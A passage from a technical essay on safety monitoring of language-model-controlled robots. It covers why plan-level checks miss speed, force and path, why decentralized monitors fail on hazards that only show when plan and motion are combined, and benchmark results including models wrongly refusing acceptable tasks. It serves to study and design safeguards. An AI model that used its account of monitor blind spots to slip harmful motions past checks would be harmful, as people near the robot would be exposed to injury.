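| People nearby | Sometimes | The symbolic state may omit them or be out of date |
| Force | No | close(microwave) is the same text for a gentle push and a slam |
| Speed | No | The step doesn't say how fast the arm will move |
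| Path | No | In most systems, the motion planner hasn't computed it yet |
| Timing | Only the order of events | Steps have no fixed length |

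## The plan "wipe the table" leaves out the dangerous motion

When a plan-level monitor approves the step "wipe the table", it approves every motion that would carry out the step, because it receives neither the arm's speed nor its path. The arm could move a cloth across the table in slow, overlapping strokes, or it could cover the same surface in fast sweeps and hit any hand resting there.

### Approving a step approves its refinements

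Let R be the set of refinements of a step in the present scene, H the set of harmful motions, and L the set of motions that everything below the monitor allows. Approving the step is safe only if

R ∩ L ∩ H = ∅,

which means that no motion belongs to all three sets. A designer can achieve this by building a robot that is too slow, light or soft to hurt anyone while it wipes, so that R contains no harmful motion. Otherwise something below the monitor, such as a speed limit in the controller, has to remove the harmful ones.

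If the remaining refinements include both a harmful wipe and a harmless one, the plan-level monitor cannot see the harm, because both wipes have the same text before the step begins. A monitor that also checks between steps gets its next update when the wipe is over, after the arm has already hit the hand.

Such a harm can matter even if it is rare. If a motion planner refines the plan into a harmful motion once in 1,000 wipes, a robot that wipes a table three times a day will make about one harmful wipe a year on average. The text of the plan for that wipe doesn't distinguish it from the year's other 1,094.

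### The downward refinement property

Planning researchers studied a related problem in the early 1990s. A hierarchical planner first finds an abstract plan, such as "fetch the cloth, wipe the table", and then fills in details such as routes and grasps. If it can't, it has to go back and change the abstract plan, which takes time.

*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) defines a hierarchy as having this property if, whenever a problem has a concrete solution, every abstract solution can be refined into a concrete one without going back to a more abstract level. The paper also gives conditions that a program can check quickly to establish that a hierarchy has the property. Bacchus and Yang's later paper, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, calls the property a strong requirement that is not often met in practice, so it models how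 much computation planning takes using the probability that an abstract plan can be refined. If that probability were 25% for each plan, independently of the others, a planner would need four attempts on average.

The property concerns feasibility, which requires only one workable refinement. Safety requires that every refinement the robot might use be harmless. Suppose "wipe the table" has 1,000 refinements. If obstacles block 999 of them, the robot can still wipe the table. But if 999 are harmless and one would hit someone's hand, approving the step is unsafe unless something stops the robot from using that one.

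Making the robot more capable therefore never makes a step less feasible, but it can make the step less safe. A faster arm has more ways to wipe a table, and some of the extra motions may be harmful. A planner usually detects an infeasible step before the arm moves, whereas a harmful motion may go unnoticed until it hurts someone.

The robot carries out only one refinement at a time, so the software below the monitor only needs to choose a harmless one reliably, provided one exists. If several children are doing homework at the table, there may be no safe way to wipe it. The lower layers can then only stop the arm, and someone or something has to change the plan, for example by adding a step that asks the children to move.

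### What the words leave open

The words "wipe the table" don't specify a speed. To cover a 1.2 by 0.8 metre table with a cloth 20 centimetres wide, the robot needs four strokes totalling 4.8 metres. This takes about 19 seconds at 0.25 m/s and about 3 seconds at 1.5 m/s, ignoring the turns. A motion planner that minimises time will produce the faster motion unless it has a speed limit.

The plan also doesn't specify how hard to press. Dried sauce needs more pressure than crumbs, but the step is the same for both. Nor does the plan specify the path. The strokes can run in either direction, and the arm's elbow may swing out over the edge of the table where someone is sitting, even though the gripper stays over the table.

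The plan also leaves out where people's hands are. A symbolic state might include near(person_1, table), which is true whether the person's hands are in their lap or on the table. An engineer could add on(hand_1, table) to the vocabulary, but someone can reach across a table in less than a second, so the result could be out of date just after the monitor checks it.

Ma and colleagues say that reasoning in language leaves out forces, friction and timing, on which physical safety depends. They report that robot arms have used excessive force after misinterpreting instructions such as "move quickly". They also reject the assumption that better reasoning necessarily makes a robot safer. In the table example, a more capable language model could write "wipe the table slowly", which would rule out some harmful motions. But the controller would still need a numerical speed, and a plan-level monitor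 could not confirm that the arm kept to it.

The same action can also have very different results in different physical conditions, and Ma and colleagues conclude that checks made before execution are fundamentally insufficient. This is true of a plan check that works alone, but it would be too strong a conclusion for a robot whose lower layers limit the motion, because approving the step could then be safe.

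Safety tests of plans often leave out motion in the same way. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark whose hazards include collisions, spills and falling objects. A program that checks each plan symbolically can detect missing safety steps, steps in the wrong order and misused objects, but not that the robot grasped a glass too hard, because the action "grasp" has the same preconditions and effects at any force.

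### Two wipes against a hand

Suppose the arm has an effective mass of 4 kg and hits a hand that is free to move. The values in ISO/TS 15066 for a hand are an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. The reduced mass is 4 × 0.6 / 4.6 = 0.522 kg. The force formula from the collision model, F = v√(μk), then gives

- at 0.25 m/s, F = 0.25 × √(0.522 × 75,000) ≈ 49 N;
- at 1.5 m/s, F = 1.5 × √(0.522 × 75,000) ≈ 297 N.

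The pain limits for the back of the hand are 280 N for a brief knock and 140 N for longer contact. The slow wipe stays well below both, while the fast wipe exceeds the higher limit by only about 6%. The fast wipe would therefore probably hurt a free hand rather than seriously injure it.

The force is much higher if the hand can't move away, for example because it is resting against a heavy pot. The reduced mass is then the full 4 kg. The slow wipe stays just under the 140 N limit, and the fast wipe reaches nearly three times the 280 N limit.

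| | Slow wipe | Fast wipe |
|---|---|---|
| Plan step | wipe(table) | wipe(table) |
| Gripper speed | 0.25 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Peak force on a free hand | 49 N | 297 N |
| Peak force on a trapped hand | 137 N | 822 N |
| Distance needed to stop at 2 m/s² | 1.6 cm | 56 cm |

An actuator-level monitor can easily distinguish the two wipes because one is six times as fast as the other, but whether it stops the fast wipe depends on its settings. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* lists two of the safety presets on a UR10e, a common collaborative arm. The second most restrictive preset limits the tool to 0.75 m/s, so it would not permit the fast wipe. The least restrictive allows 5 m/s. An engineer who chose that preset by mistake could change it, but no setting in the plan-level monitor would help.

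The monitor has to act before contact. In the collision model, the force peaks after a quarter of the oscillation that two masses joined by a spring would make, which is

t = (π/2)√(μ/k) ≈ 4 milliseconds.

A controller that receives 1,000 readings a second gets about four in that time. Detecting the collision can still help, because the robot can then back away instead of pinning the hand, but detection comes too late to reduce the first peak much.

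A speed limit works even if the monitor has no information about hands, but the robot also wipes slowly when the room is empty, taking 19 seconds instead of 3. Speed and separation monitoring would allow the fast wipe when nobody is near, but the arm would have to start braking at least 56 centimetres from a resting hand.

A hand moving towards the arm also increases the force. As Zanella and colleagues explain, the speed in the formula is the relative speed, so a hand moving at 1 m/s into the slow wipe would be hit with about 247 N. They ask how a robot could remain safe if someone ran into it while it was standing still. A limit on the arm's own speed can't rule out every painful contact, but it can limit how much the arm adds to the force.

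The figure of 297 N is also only an estimate. The tests in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* comprised 2,250 collisions between robots and a measuring device. In some configurations, a robot could move at up to four times the speed that ISO/TS 15066 prescribes and still meet the force limits. Padding reduced the force of brief impacts by about 40%. The paper extends the formula to include the energy that the padding absorbs:

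F = √(k(μv² − k_s d²)),

where k_s is the padding's stiffness and d is the thickness by which it can compress. With the paper's example values of 3,000 N/m and 16 millimetres, the fast wipe's force on a free hand falls from 297 N to about 174 N. The motion and the plan are unchanged, but the wipe is now within the limit for a brief impact. This works only if the padded part of the arm is the part that hits the hand.

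### SENTINEL's plans and executions

A plan can also leave the positions of objects unspecified. Zhan and colleagues, whose microwave test appeared earlier, designed SENTINEL to evaluate a language model's safety at three levels. At the semantic level, the model translates safety rules from English into LTL. At the plan level, a program checks the model's plans against the correct LTL rules. At the trajectory level, a simulated robot carries out the task, and the program checks what happened.

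For the plan level, each model wrote five plans for each of 91 household tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome. The trajectory level used 211 scenes, with five runs each, in AI2-THOR, a simulator with more detailed physical interactions. At this level, the model wrote a plan and then expanded each step into simulator actions such as PickupObject and PutObject.

SENTINEL merges the runs of a task into a tree that branches wherever they differ. It then checks the tree with computation tree logic, which uses A for "on every branch" and E for "on some branch". Safety rules use A and goals use E, so the logic distinguishes safety from feasibility. However, the tree contains only the runs that the simulator produced. If 5% of the possible executions were harmful, five independent runs would all be harmless with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Zhan and colleagues therefore say that SENTINEL detects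 violations but doesn't guarantee that there are none.

The table gives the results for the five language models that they tested at both levels.

| Model | Safe plans | Safe executions | Executions both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
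| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |

DeepSeek V3.1 produced the safest plans, yet nearly two-thirds of its executions broke a rule. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop in safety from plan to execution to the action details and the controllers. For example, a model might supply coordinates that sent the robot along an unsafe path, and the controller usually could not detect the danger partway through.

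The drop is 23 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 37 for Claude Opus 4.7, but these figures don't measure how much danger execution added to safe plans, because the two levels used different simulators and tasks. Many of the AI2-THOR scenes also contained hazards that the team had deliberately placed along the robot's route or at its destination. The choice of tasks matters a great deal. For the older GPT-5, 73.9% of plans in VirtualHome were safe, while the share of safe executions in AI2-THOR was 86.4% on short tasks and 10.3% on long ones. A more direct test would take plans that had passed the check, execute them in the same simulator, and count how many executions broke a rule.

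The trajectories in SENTINEL are sequences of discrete simulator actions rather than joint motions, and a path planner moves the robot between positions on a map. The rules contain no joint speeds or pressing forces, so SENTINEL could not distinguish the slow wipe from the fast one. Its results therefore support the claim that safe-looking plans leave out dangerous details of position, but they aren't evidence about speed or force. Zhan and colleagues suggest adding a logic for continuous signals, which could express limits on both.

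A high share of safe executions can also mean that the robot did very little. Among the models that received camera images, Gemma-3-27B was the safest at 77.3%, but it completed only 30.5% of its tasks.

The team also tested whether feedback could make Claude Opus 4.7's executions safer. Feedback from the formal check raised the share of safe executions by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 points for feedback from the judge used in the microwave test. Task success improved about equally with both, so the formal check's advantage was specific to safety.

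The judge's weak results make sense, since it missed or misidentified nearly 83% of the unsafe trajectories. But it objected correctly to about 17% of the unsafe trajectories and wrongly to only 5% of the safe ones, so Zhan and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they call its verdicts essentially uncorrelated with the actual hazards.

### A kettle beside a phone and a candle beside a towel

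In one of SENTINEL's scenes, the robot has to put a kettle full of water on a stove near a phone. The plan names the stove but not the burner, and on some burners the kettle would be close enough that it could get the phone wet. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the planner could add a step that moves the phone first, or the controller could choose a burner at least 0.5 distance units from the phone.

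SENTINEL's plan-level rules already include "do not put liquid next to sophisticated electronics". This rule can catch a plan that explicitly puts the kettle next to the phone, but to catch "put the kettle on the stove", the monitor also needs information about which burner the robot will use and where the phone is.

In the candle tasks, the robot picks up a lit candle in a bathroom and carries it to a counter or shelf. A safety rule forbids bringing the lit candle within half a metre of anything flammable. The plan can be as simple as "pick up the candle, put it on the counter", and the danger may lie entirely in the route the robot takes to the counter. In one run, the controller took the candle straight past a towel. Over 100 runs of 20 such tasks, GPT-5 never completed the task without breaking a safety rule.

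Zhan and colleagues then tried to remove the harmful refinements below the plan. They added a check that ran before each simulator action while the robot held a lit candle. If a flammable object was visible within a set distance, the check replaced the next action with one that put out the candle. The robot then continued along the same route with the candle unlit. The check made the run with the towel safe but failed in most of the 20 tasks, because the robot often didn't have the flammable object in view and the check didn't address other dangers, such as hitting an open door.

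Putting out the candle can also defeat the purpose of the task, for instance if someone wants its light. The robot would then have to move the towel or find a better place for the candle. The check used the distance between the candle and the towel, but it also used the facts that the candle was lit and the towel was flammable, so it was not purely actuator-level.

### Cruise's pullover in October 2023

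A robotaxi crash in San Francisco shows how an ordinary step like pulling over can injure someone in the real world, although no language model directed the car. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Pulling over was supposed to make the situation safer. Drawing on the investigation that Cruise commissioned, Koopman explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", which despite its name means only a stable stop. According to Cruise's summary of the technical findings, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. A mapping error contributed, because the software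 failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

Suppose a plan-level monitor had received only the step "pull over" and the statement "side impact". It would have received the same words after a minor scrape with another car, when pulling over would have been sensible. As with the hand on the table, the danger depended on where a person was, which neither the step nor the statement included.

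According to Koopman, a camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them after the collision. The harm was therefore visible to the car's full set of sensors, and the failure was an error of judgement. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. It started to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and the staff connected when it was already moving.

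The car eventually ended the pullover because of data about its own motion. About two seconds after it began to move again, its left front wheel started spinning because the pedestrian's body was resisting the movement. The car detected the wheel slip, entered a degraded mode and slowed to a stop roughly five seconds after the spinning began. It might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. When the car stopped, its software still had not recognised that someone was underneath.

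## Harms that show only when plan and motion are compared

A plan-level monitor can detect the metal can in the microwave, and an actuator-level monitor can detect the fast wipe. Some harms get past both monitors even though their combined information would reveal them. Suppose a robot carries a pan of hot oil across a kitchen, and its path passes over someone's lap. The plan-level monitor receives information that the oil is hot but not where the pan will travel, and carrying hot oil is safe on a clear path. The actuator-level monitor receives the path, which would be safe if the pan were cold and empty, but it has no information about the oil.

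A harmful execution belongs to this class if each monitor's record of it, up to the last moment when intervening would help, matches that monitor's record of some harmless execution. It must also be true that no single harmless execution matches both records. In the example of the hot pan, the actuator-level monitor would record the same thing if the pan were cold, and the plan-level monitor would record the same thing if the path were clear.

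*SafeStage* (2026), which evaluates the safety of robot manipulation, includes a similar example of a robot putting a hammer into a bin that contains a fragile object. The outcome depends on the hammer's trajectory, its clearance from the object, any contact and how the objects settle. A plan-level monitor could receive the word "fragile" and an actuator-level monitor could receive the clearance, but neither fact alone is enough to identify the harm.

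### A pan of hot oil

Suppose the robot carries a pan 1,000 times. The pan holds hot oil in 10% of the carries, and the path crosses a person in 5%, independently of what the pan holds. Both happen in 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 carries, so 0.5% of the carries are dangerous.

| Rule | Carries blocked | Blocked needlessly | Dangerous carries missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ban hot pans | 100 | 95 (95%) | 0 |
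| Ban paths that cross a person | 50 | 45 (90%) | 0 |
| Block only if both are true | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Either monitor alone can prevent every burn, but only by blocking many harmless carries. In the earlier microwave example, the joint signals carried no information about the danger, whereas here each monitor has part of the evidence. A hot pan alone raises the chance of danger from 0.5% to 5%, and a crossing path alone raises it to 10%. If a missed burn does harm C and a needless stop does harm c, banning crossing paths is worthwhile once C exceeds 9c, and banning hot pans once C exceeds 19c.

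In a real kitchen, hot pans may be more likely than cool ones to be carried along a path that crosses a person, since people often sit where the hot food is going. If 20 of the 100 hot pans crossed a person, and the total number of crossing paths stayed at 50, the path ban would block 30 carries needlessly. The joint check would block only the 20 dangerous ones.

### A kettle that has to tilt

A robot that can't take a path past someone can often find another route, but it can't pour from a kettle without tilting it, so a ban on tilting would prevent it from making tea. A ban on carrying full kettles would too, because the robot has to bring the kettle to the cup, keeping it nearly level on the way.

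An actuator-level monitor could allow tilting only while the gripper is almost still, because a robot usually stops before it pours. This would catch a kettle that tips as the arm swings across the room. But the robot might also stop while carrying the kettle to let someone pass, and a tilt at that moment could give the same readings as a pour. The plan-level monitor can distinguish carry(kettle) from pour(kettle, cup), but it doesn't receive the tilt readings.

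### Co-observability

Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, studied when several supervisors, each with its own partial record, can jointly enforce a specification. The condition, called co-observability, is that whenever the next event would break the specification, at least one supervisor that can block the event has a record showing that it must be blocked.

In symbols, let L be the set of possible sequences of events and K the set of permitted ones, including their beginnings. Pᵢ deletes the events that supervisor i doesn't observe, so Pᵢ⁻¹(Pᵢ(s)) is the set of all sequences that look like s to that supervisor. K is co-observable if, for every s in K and every event σ that someone can block, whenever sσ is in L but not in K, some supervisor i that can block σ has

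Pᵢ⁻¹(Pᵢ(s))σ ∩ K = ∅.

The formula means that σ is never permitted after any sequence that looks like s to supervisor i. *Know Means No* (Ricker and Rudie, 2000) restates the main theorem that supervisors that enforce exactly K exist if and only if K is controllable and co-observable. With a single supervisor, co-observability reduces to the ordinary observability described earlier.

In the pan example, let s be "the robot picks up a hot pan and selects a crossing path", let σ be "the carry begins", and suppose either monitor can block σ. The plan-level monitor cannot distinguish s from picking up a hot pan and selecting a clear path. The actuator-level monitor cannot distinguish s from picking up a cold pan and selecting a crossing path. K permits σ after either of these alternatives, so the condition fails for both monitors and K is not co-observable.

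The condition fails for a different reason with the kettle. Here s is "the carry step begins" and σ is "the kettle tilts". The plan-level monitor's record shows that tilting is forbidden, but this monitor acts only before or between steps, so it can't stop the arm from tilting the kettle during one. The actuator-level monitor can stop the tilt, but its record is the same as it would be at the start of a pour.

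A designer can fall back on a stricter specification that is co-observable, but Ricker and Rudie note that there is no unique largest one. In the pan example, the designer could ban hot pans, which still permits cold pans on crossing paths, or ban crossing paths, which still permits hot pans on clear ones. Neither ban permits everything the other does, and a specification that permitted everything either ban permits would be the original K again.

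Komenda and Masopust (2015), in *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication*, explain that an algorithm can decide whether suitable supervisors exist for a finite model if the supervisors only have to keep the system safe. If they must also ensure that the system can always finish its task, no algorithm can decide every case.

### What changes when the monitors communicate

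Ricker and Rudie describe what happens when supervisors pool their records. Each supervisor's record fits a set of situations, and pooling keeps only the situations that are in every set. For the dangerous carry, the plan-level monitor's record fits "hot pan, clear path" and "hot pan, crossing path", while the actuator-level monitor's record fits "hot pan, crossing path" and "cold pan, crossing path". Only "hot pan, crossing path" fits both records, so a joint check can block this carry and allow the other 995.

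In the pan example, the monitors need even less communication than this if the designers change how the robot combines the two verdicts. Komenda and Masopust call the original scheme permissive, because a supervisor that is unsure allows the event. Ricker's *An Overview of Synchronous Communication for Control of Decentralized Discrete-Event Systems* describes another option, in which an unsure supervisor can answer "disable unless another knows to enable". The plan-level monitor would then clear every carry with a cold pan, and the actuator-level monitor would clear every carry with a free path. The robot would block only the carries that neither monitor cleared, which are those where the pan is hot and the path crosses someone.

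Each clearance would have to apply to only one hazard. A path free of people rules out spilling oil on a person, but it is no reason to let the robot put metal in a microwave.

For the kettle, the plan-level monitor needs some control over tilting. It could send the name of the current step to the actuator-level monitor, which would lift its tilt limit for pour(kettle, cup) and restore it for carry(kettle). If the arm can tilt the kettle by 60° a second and the message for carry(kettle) arrives half a second late, the kettle could tilt by 30° before the limit applies. The robot could avoid this by keeping the kettle upright and still until the limit is back in force.

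Pooling can also come too late. Ricker and Rudie give an abstract example in which one supervisor observes event α, the other observes β, and safety depends on which came first. Once both have happened, the pooled records don't contain their order. For example, an actuator-level monitor might register that the gripper knocked a glass, while a plan-level monitor registers that someone replaced the glass. If the knock came second, the new glass may be cracked, and the robot shouldn't pour boiling water into it. Timestamps from a shared clock would solve this problem. Ricker and Rudie also point out that a scheme in which supervisors send queries only when unsure can be highly sensitive to small delays.

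### The semantic safety filter

Brunke and colleagues built a filter that combines the names of objects with the robot's motion. It starts with a labelled 3D map. To build the map, the robot's software takes roughly 50 to 200 colour images with depth readings, divides each image into objects, and matches the objects across images to form one cloud of points for each. It then labels each object with the category from a list that best matches its appearance.

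A language model (GPT-4o in the tests) then receives a short description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper and the name of one object on the map. Separate queries ask for three kinds of constraint:

- Spatial relations to avoid, such as holding a cup of water above a laptop. The filter supports 12 relations, including "under" and "around".
- Objects that the robot should approach with extra caution.
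- Whether the robot may freely rotate the object it is holding.

The system uses a separate prompt for each pair of objects and each relation, repeats it several times, and takes the majority answer. On a test set of more than 50 constraints, this method found 99% of the correct constraints, and 60% of the constraints it produced were correct, so its errors were mostly needless restrictions. A single prompt for everything found 78% of the correct constraints, and 29% of those it produced were correct. The team had adjusted the prompt until it performed well enough on this test set, so accuracy on new objects could be lower.

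Next, the software translates each answer into a form the filter can use. For "above the laptop", it copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth shape around both sets of points. The function h is zero on the surface of this shape and positive outside it. The filter uses the barrier-function condition described earlier to treat the column of air above the laptop much like a solid object.

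A caution label makes the filter slow the gripper sooner. In one demonstration, the team replaced α(h) = h² with α(h) = ¼h², which cuts the permitted rate of approach to a quarter at every value of h. For rotation, the filter only adds a penalty for turning the gripper away from its orientation at pick-up, which discourages rotation but doesn't rule it out.

The filter ran 45 times a second on a real Franka arm. A person steered the arm through three scenes with different objects in its gripper, five times for each combination of scene and object. The table gives the average share of time steps in which at least one constraint was broken, for six of the eight combinations.

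| Scene and held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The geometric filter did perfectly with the sponge, which needs no special constraints, but it let the cup of water spend most of its time in forbidden places around the books. Brunke and colleagues counted violations against the constraints that the semantic filter had generated, so the zeros in the last column show that the filter reliably enforced those constraints, but not that the constraints were right.

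The filter didn't slow users down in a small study of a bottle-moving task. They completed 132 transfers an hour with it and 120 without it. The team also combined the filter with learned motion policies for five tasks in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove.

The filter would still discourage tilting the kettle during a pour as much as during a carry, because its rotation limit depends on the object in the gripper and not on the current step. An engineer could fix this by letting the plan switch the penalty off. The test scenes were also static apart from the object the robot was moving, so the results don't show what would happen if a person walked into the path of a hot pan.

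### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Some later systems give the model an image instead of a list of names. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model that receives the instruction and one picture of the scene. The model first decides whether to reject the task, as it does with putting a metal cup in a microwave, which is dangerous whatever path the arm takes. Otherwise it lists pairs of objects with a relation to avoid, such as a cup above a laptop. Software turns each pair into a risk field, a smooth function that is highest in the forbidden region, and steers the held object around that region.

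The team tested three simulated tasks that each had a preventable hazard, along with a safe variant of each task. One task was to move coffee next to a laptop, and another was to carry raw steak that could drip on things. The table shows the average share of runs that the robot completed without entering a hazardous region.

| Method | Hazardous tasks | Safe variants | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
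| Image and instruction, with risk fields | 65.9% | 97.0% | 81.4% |
| Instruction only | 15.6% | 75.6% | 45.6% |
| Text description of the scene | 2.2% | 66.8% | 34.5% |
| Collision avoidance only | 3.3% | 100% | 51.7% |

Collision avoidance came second overall only because it didn't disturb the safe variants. The text method borrows Brunke and colleagues' idea of reasoning from a description, but it isn't their full filter. It scored poorly partly because it failed to name the target object in the drawer task, which made the robot fail even when there was no hazard. On a real arm, the new system completed all five coffee runs and four of the five steak runs safely, compared with one in five for collision avoidance.

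Every version of the model rejected all 96 runs of the tasks it should have rejected. The versions differed in how many runs of acceptable tasks they rejected. With the image and a fixed set of functions for reporting hazards, the model wrongly rejected none of 183 runs. With a text description in place of the image, it wrongly rejected 54. With the image but without the functions, it wrongly rejected 127.

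This system also has difficulty with the pan and the kettle. It takes its picture before the robot moves, so the risk field wouldn't include a person who arrived later. Its relations cover positions such as "above" and "inside", but not tilting. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues leave for future work hazards that depend on earlier actions or length of exposure.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes CORE, which infers constraints from camera images and updates them while the robot moves, without needing a person to supply rules for each setting. But Sosa Guzmán and colleagues point out that CORE's hazard regions depend only on the surroundings, not on what the robot is doing. As with the ban on crossing paths, a robot that used such regions in the kitchen would stay as far from people when carrying a cold pan as when carrying a hot one.

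People can also state the constraints themselves. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), a user gives instructions to a mobile robot, and a language module fits them into predefined templates. A perception module then locates the objects and areas the user mentioned, and a safety filter enforces the resulting constraints.

A spatial relation such as "above" can be too crude for judging risk. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of a shelf above a laptop. A cup of water carried over the shelf is still above the laptop, but the shelf lowers the risk because it would catch much of a spill. A filter that blocks all the space above the laptop would forbid this path needlessly.

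### Precise enforcement of the wrong constraint

A joint check depends on correct labels. If the map labels a laptop "tray", the language model has no basis for forbidding the robot to hold water above it. The filter would then compute every distance correctly, register no violations and let the cup pass over the laptop. If the map labels a tray "laptop", the filter would block a harmless path. A constraint on two objects needs both labels to be correct, so if each label is independently right 95% of the time, both are right about 90% of the time.

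There is some evidence that this is where such systems fail in practice. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, review 30 trials of CORE on a four-legged robot. The remaining failures all came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one, so a better controller wouldn't have prevented them.

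A system can label every object correctly and still miss a relation between them. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can keep well clear of the pitcher and still pull it off the table. A check on the lamp, the pitcher and the arm's path would pass unless the system also represented the cord and predicted what would happen when it tightened. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that nobody can list all such common-sense constraints in advance. It also finds no clear boundary between physical and semantic safety. The lamp example fits this finding because the danger depends on both the cord and the pull.

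### Harms outside both observations

For some harms, even the two monitors' combined record matches that of a harmless execution. Suppose someone asks a robot to empty an unmarked, opaque bottle into a bucket of diluted bleach. The bottle contains either water or an ammonia-based cleaner, which would produce toxic gas when mixed with the bleach. In both cases, the plan step is pour(bottle, bucket), the bottle weighs almost the same, and the arm makes the same motion. Communication between the monitors can't help, because neither has data on what the bottle contains. Ricker and Rudie make the same point about sequences that look alike to both supervisors.

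The evidence may be in the room but in neither record. If the robot can't see whether the lamp's cord passes through the pitcher's handle, Tsai and colleagues recommend that it look from another angle or ask the user before moving the lamp. They propose testing this with pairs of scenes that have the same request and the same lamp and pitcher positions but different cord paths.

A written record can also hide the problem. In another of their examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and something interrupts it while it rinses the cloth. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so any remaining paint may not be visible, and a task log might already list it as "cleaned". Tsai and colleagues would have the robot finish the cleaning and check the cloth, or use one that it knows is clean.

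Asking works only if the person knows the answer and the system detects that it needs to ask. SafeGate often failed to ask when a command was ambiguous. If nobody knows what is in the bottle, the robot can leave it closed, but it would then also leave bottles of water closed unless it had a sensor that could identify the liquid.

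## Whether one layer could be made to suffice

A robot with one monitor is simpler to build than a robot with two, so engineers have good reason to ask whether a better plan-level or actuator-level monitor could do the whole job. The argument that neither could has five steps:

1. A monitor's decision depends only on its observation.
2. Some harms are invisible to an actuator-level monitor, such as a metal can in a microwave.
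3. Some harms are invisible to a plan-level monitor, such as a fast wipe that hits a hand.
4. A monitor can prevent an invisible harm only by also stopping the harmless executions that look the same, and stopping all of those costs too much.
5. So neither monitor is enough by itself.

The first step is true by definition. An engineer can challenge the next two by changing what a monitor receives or what the robot can do. The fourth depends on costs, which vary from robot to robot. Even if the conclusion holds, the two monitors together may not be enough, as the example of the pan of hot oil showed.

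### Cameras and learned concepts for the actuator-level monitor

If joint readings can't reveal the danger, an engineer can add a camera. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, describe a "latent safety filter" that works from camera images. They point out that spilled sweets are easy to recognise in a picture, but the arm movements that will spill them are very hard to specify.

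The filter learns three things. A world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, z, and predicts how z will change after a given action. A classifier, ℓ(z), is negative if the state counts as a failure and positive otherwise. A value function, V, then estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] },

where z′ is the next state after action a, and E is the average over the world model's predictions.

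Suppose a robot is lifting an open bag of sweets, and ℓ is 1 while the sweets are in the bag and −1 once they have spilled. If the robot has already yanked the bottom of the bag up too fast, every action leads to a spill, so V is −1 even though nothing has fallen out yet. If a slow lift would still keep the sweets in, V is 1. The filter leaves the robot's usual policy in control until V is about to turn negative, then substitutes the action with the highest value. It therefore uses V to estimate the last moment when intervening can still prevent a spill.

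Nakamura and his co-authors report an F1 score of 0.984 for the monitor, and 63.6% fewer safety failures with the filter than an imitation-trained policy had without it. On a real Franka arm, the filter corrected people whose steering would have spilled a bag of Skittles. It also worked with other bag colours and backgrounds.

This guarantee is weaker than that of AEGIS, the collision filter described earlier. The proof for AEGIS depends on whether an ellipsoid encloses an obstacle, which an engineer can measure. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfectly computed V would give an assurance only relative to the data behind the world model and the classifier. In practice V is also an approximation, because computing it exactly would take too long.

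The average in the formula can also hide rare failures. If a slow lift spills the sweets in 10% of the world model's predictions, its value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is positive, so the filter allows it. A designer could make the filter stricter by using the worst of several predictions instead.

To detect the can in the microwave, the classifier would need labelled examples of failure, and few laboratories would damage enough ovens to collect them. An engineer could instead label pictures of metal in a running microwave as failures. This might work whenever the can is in view, but the monitor would then be using information about what the objects are, so it would no longer be an actuator-level monitor. Kim and colleagues list filters of this kind among decision-level checks.

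A filter with a camera would still need the instruction. Suppose a robot drops a wallet into a bin. This is fine if the owner asked it to throw away the old wallet, but not if the owner meant the receipt lying beside it. The images and the motion can be the same in both cases.

### Bounding the motion before it starts

Software could also give the plan-level monitor more information by computing the robot's motion before the monitor approves a step. A simulation tests one predicted motion, while reachability analysis computes every state the robot could reach, given bounds on errors and disturbances. The monitor would then approve the plan only if none of those states is unsafe. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this method to robots controlled by language models. Such a check might be enough on its own for a robot alone in a fenced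 cell, if the model of its arm is accurate.

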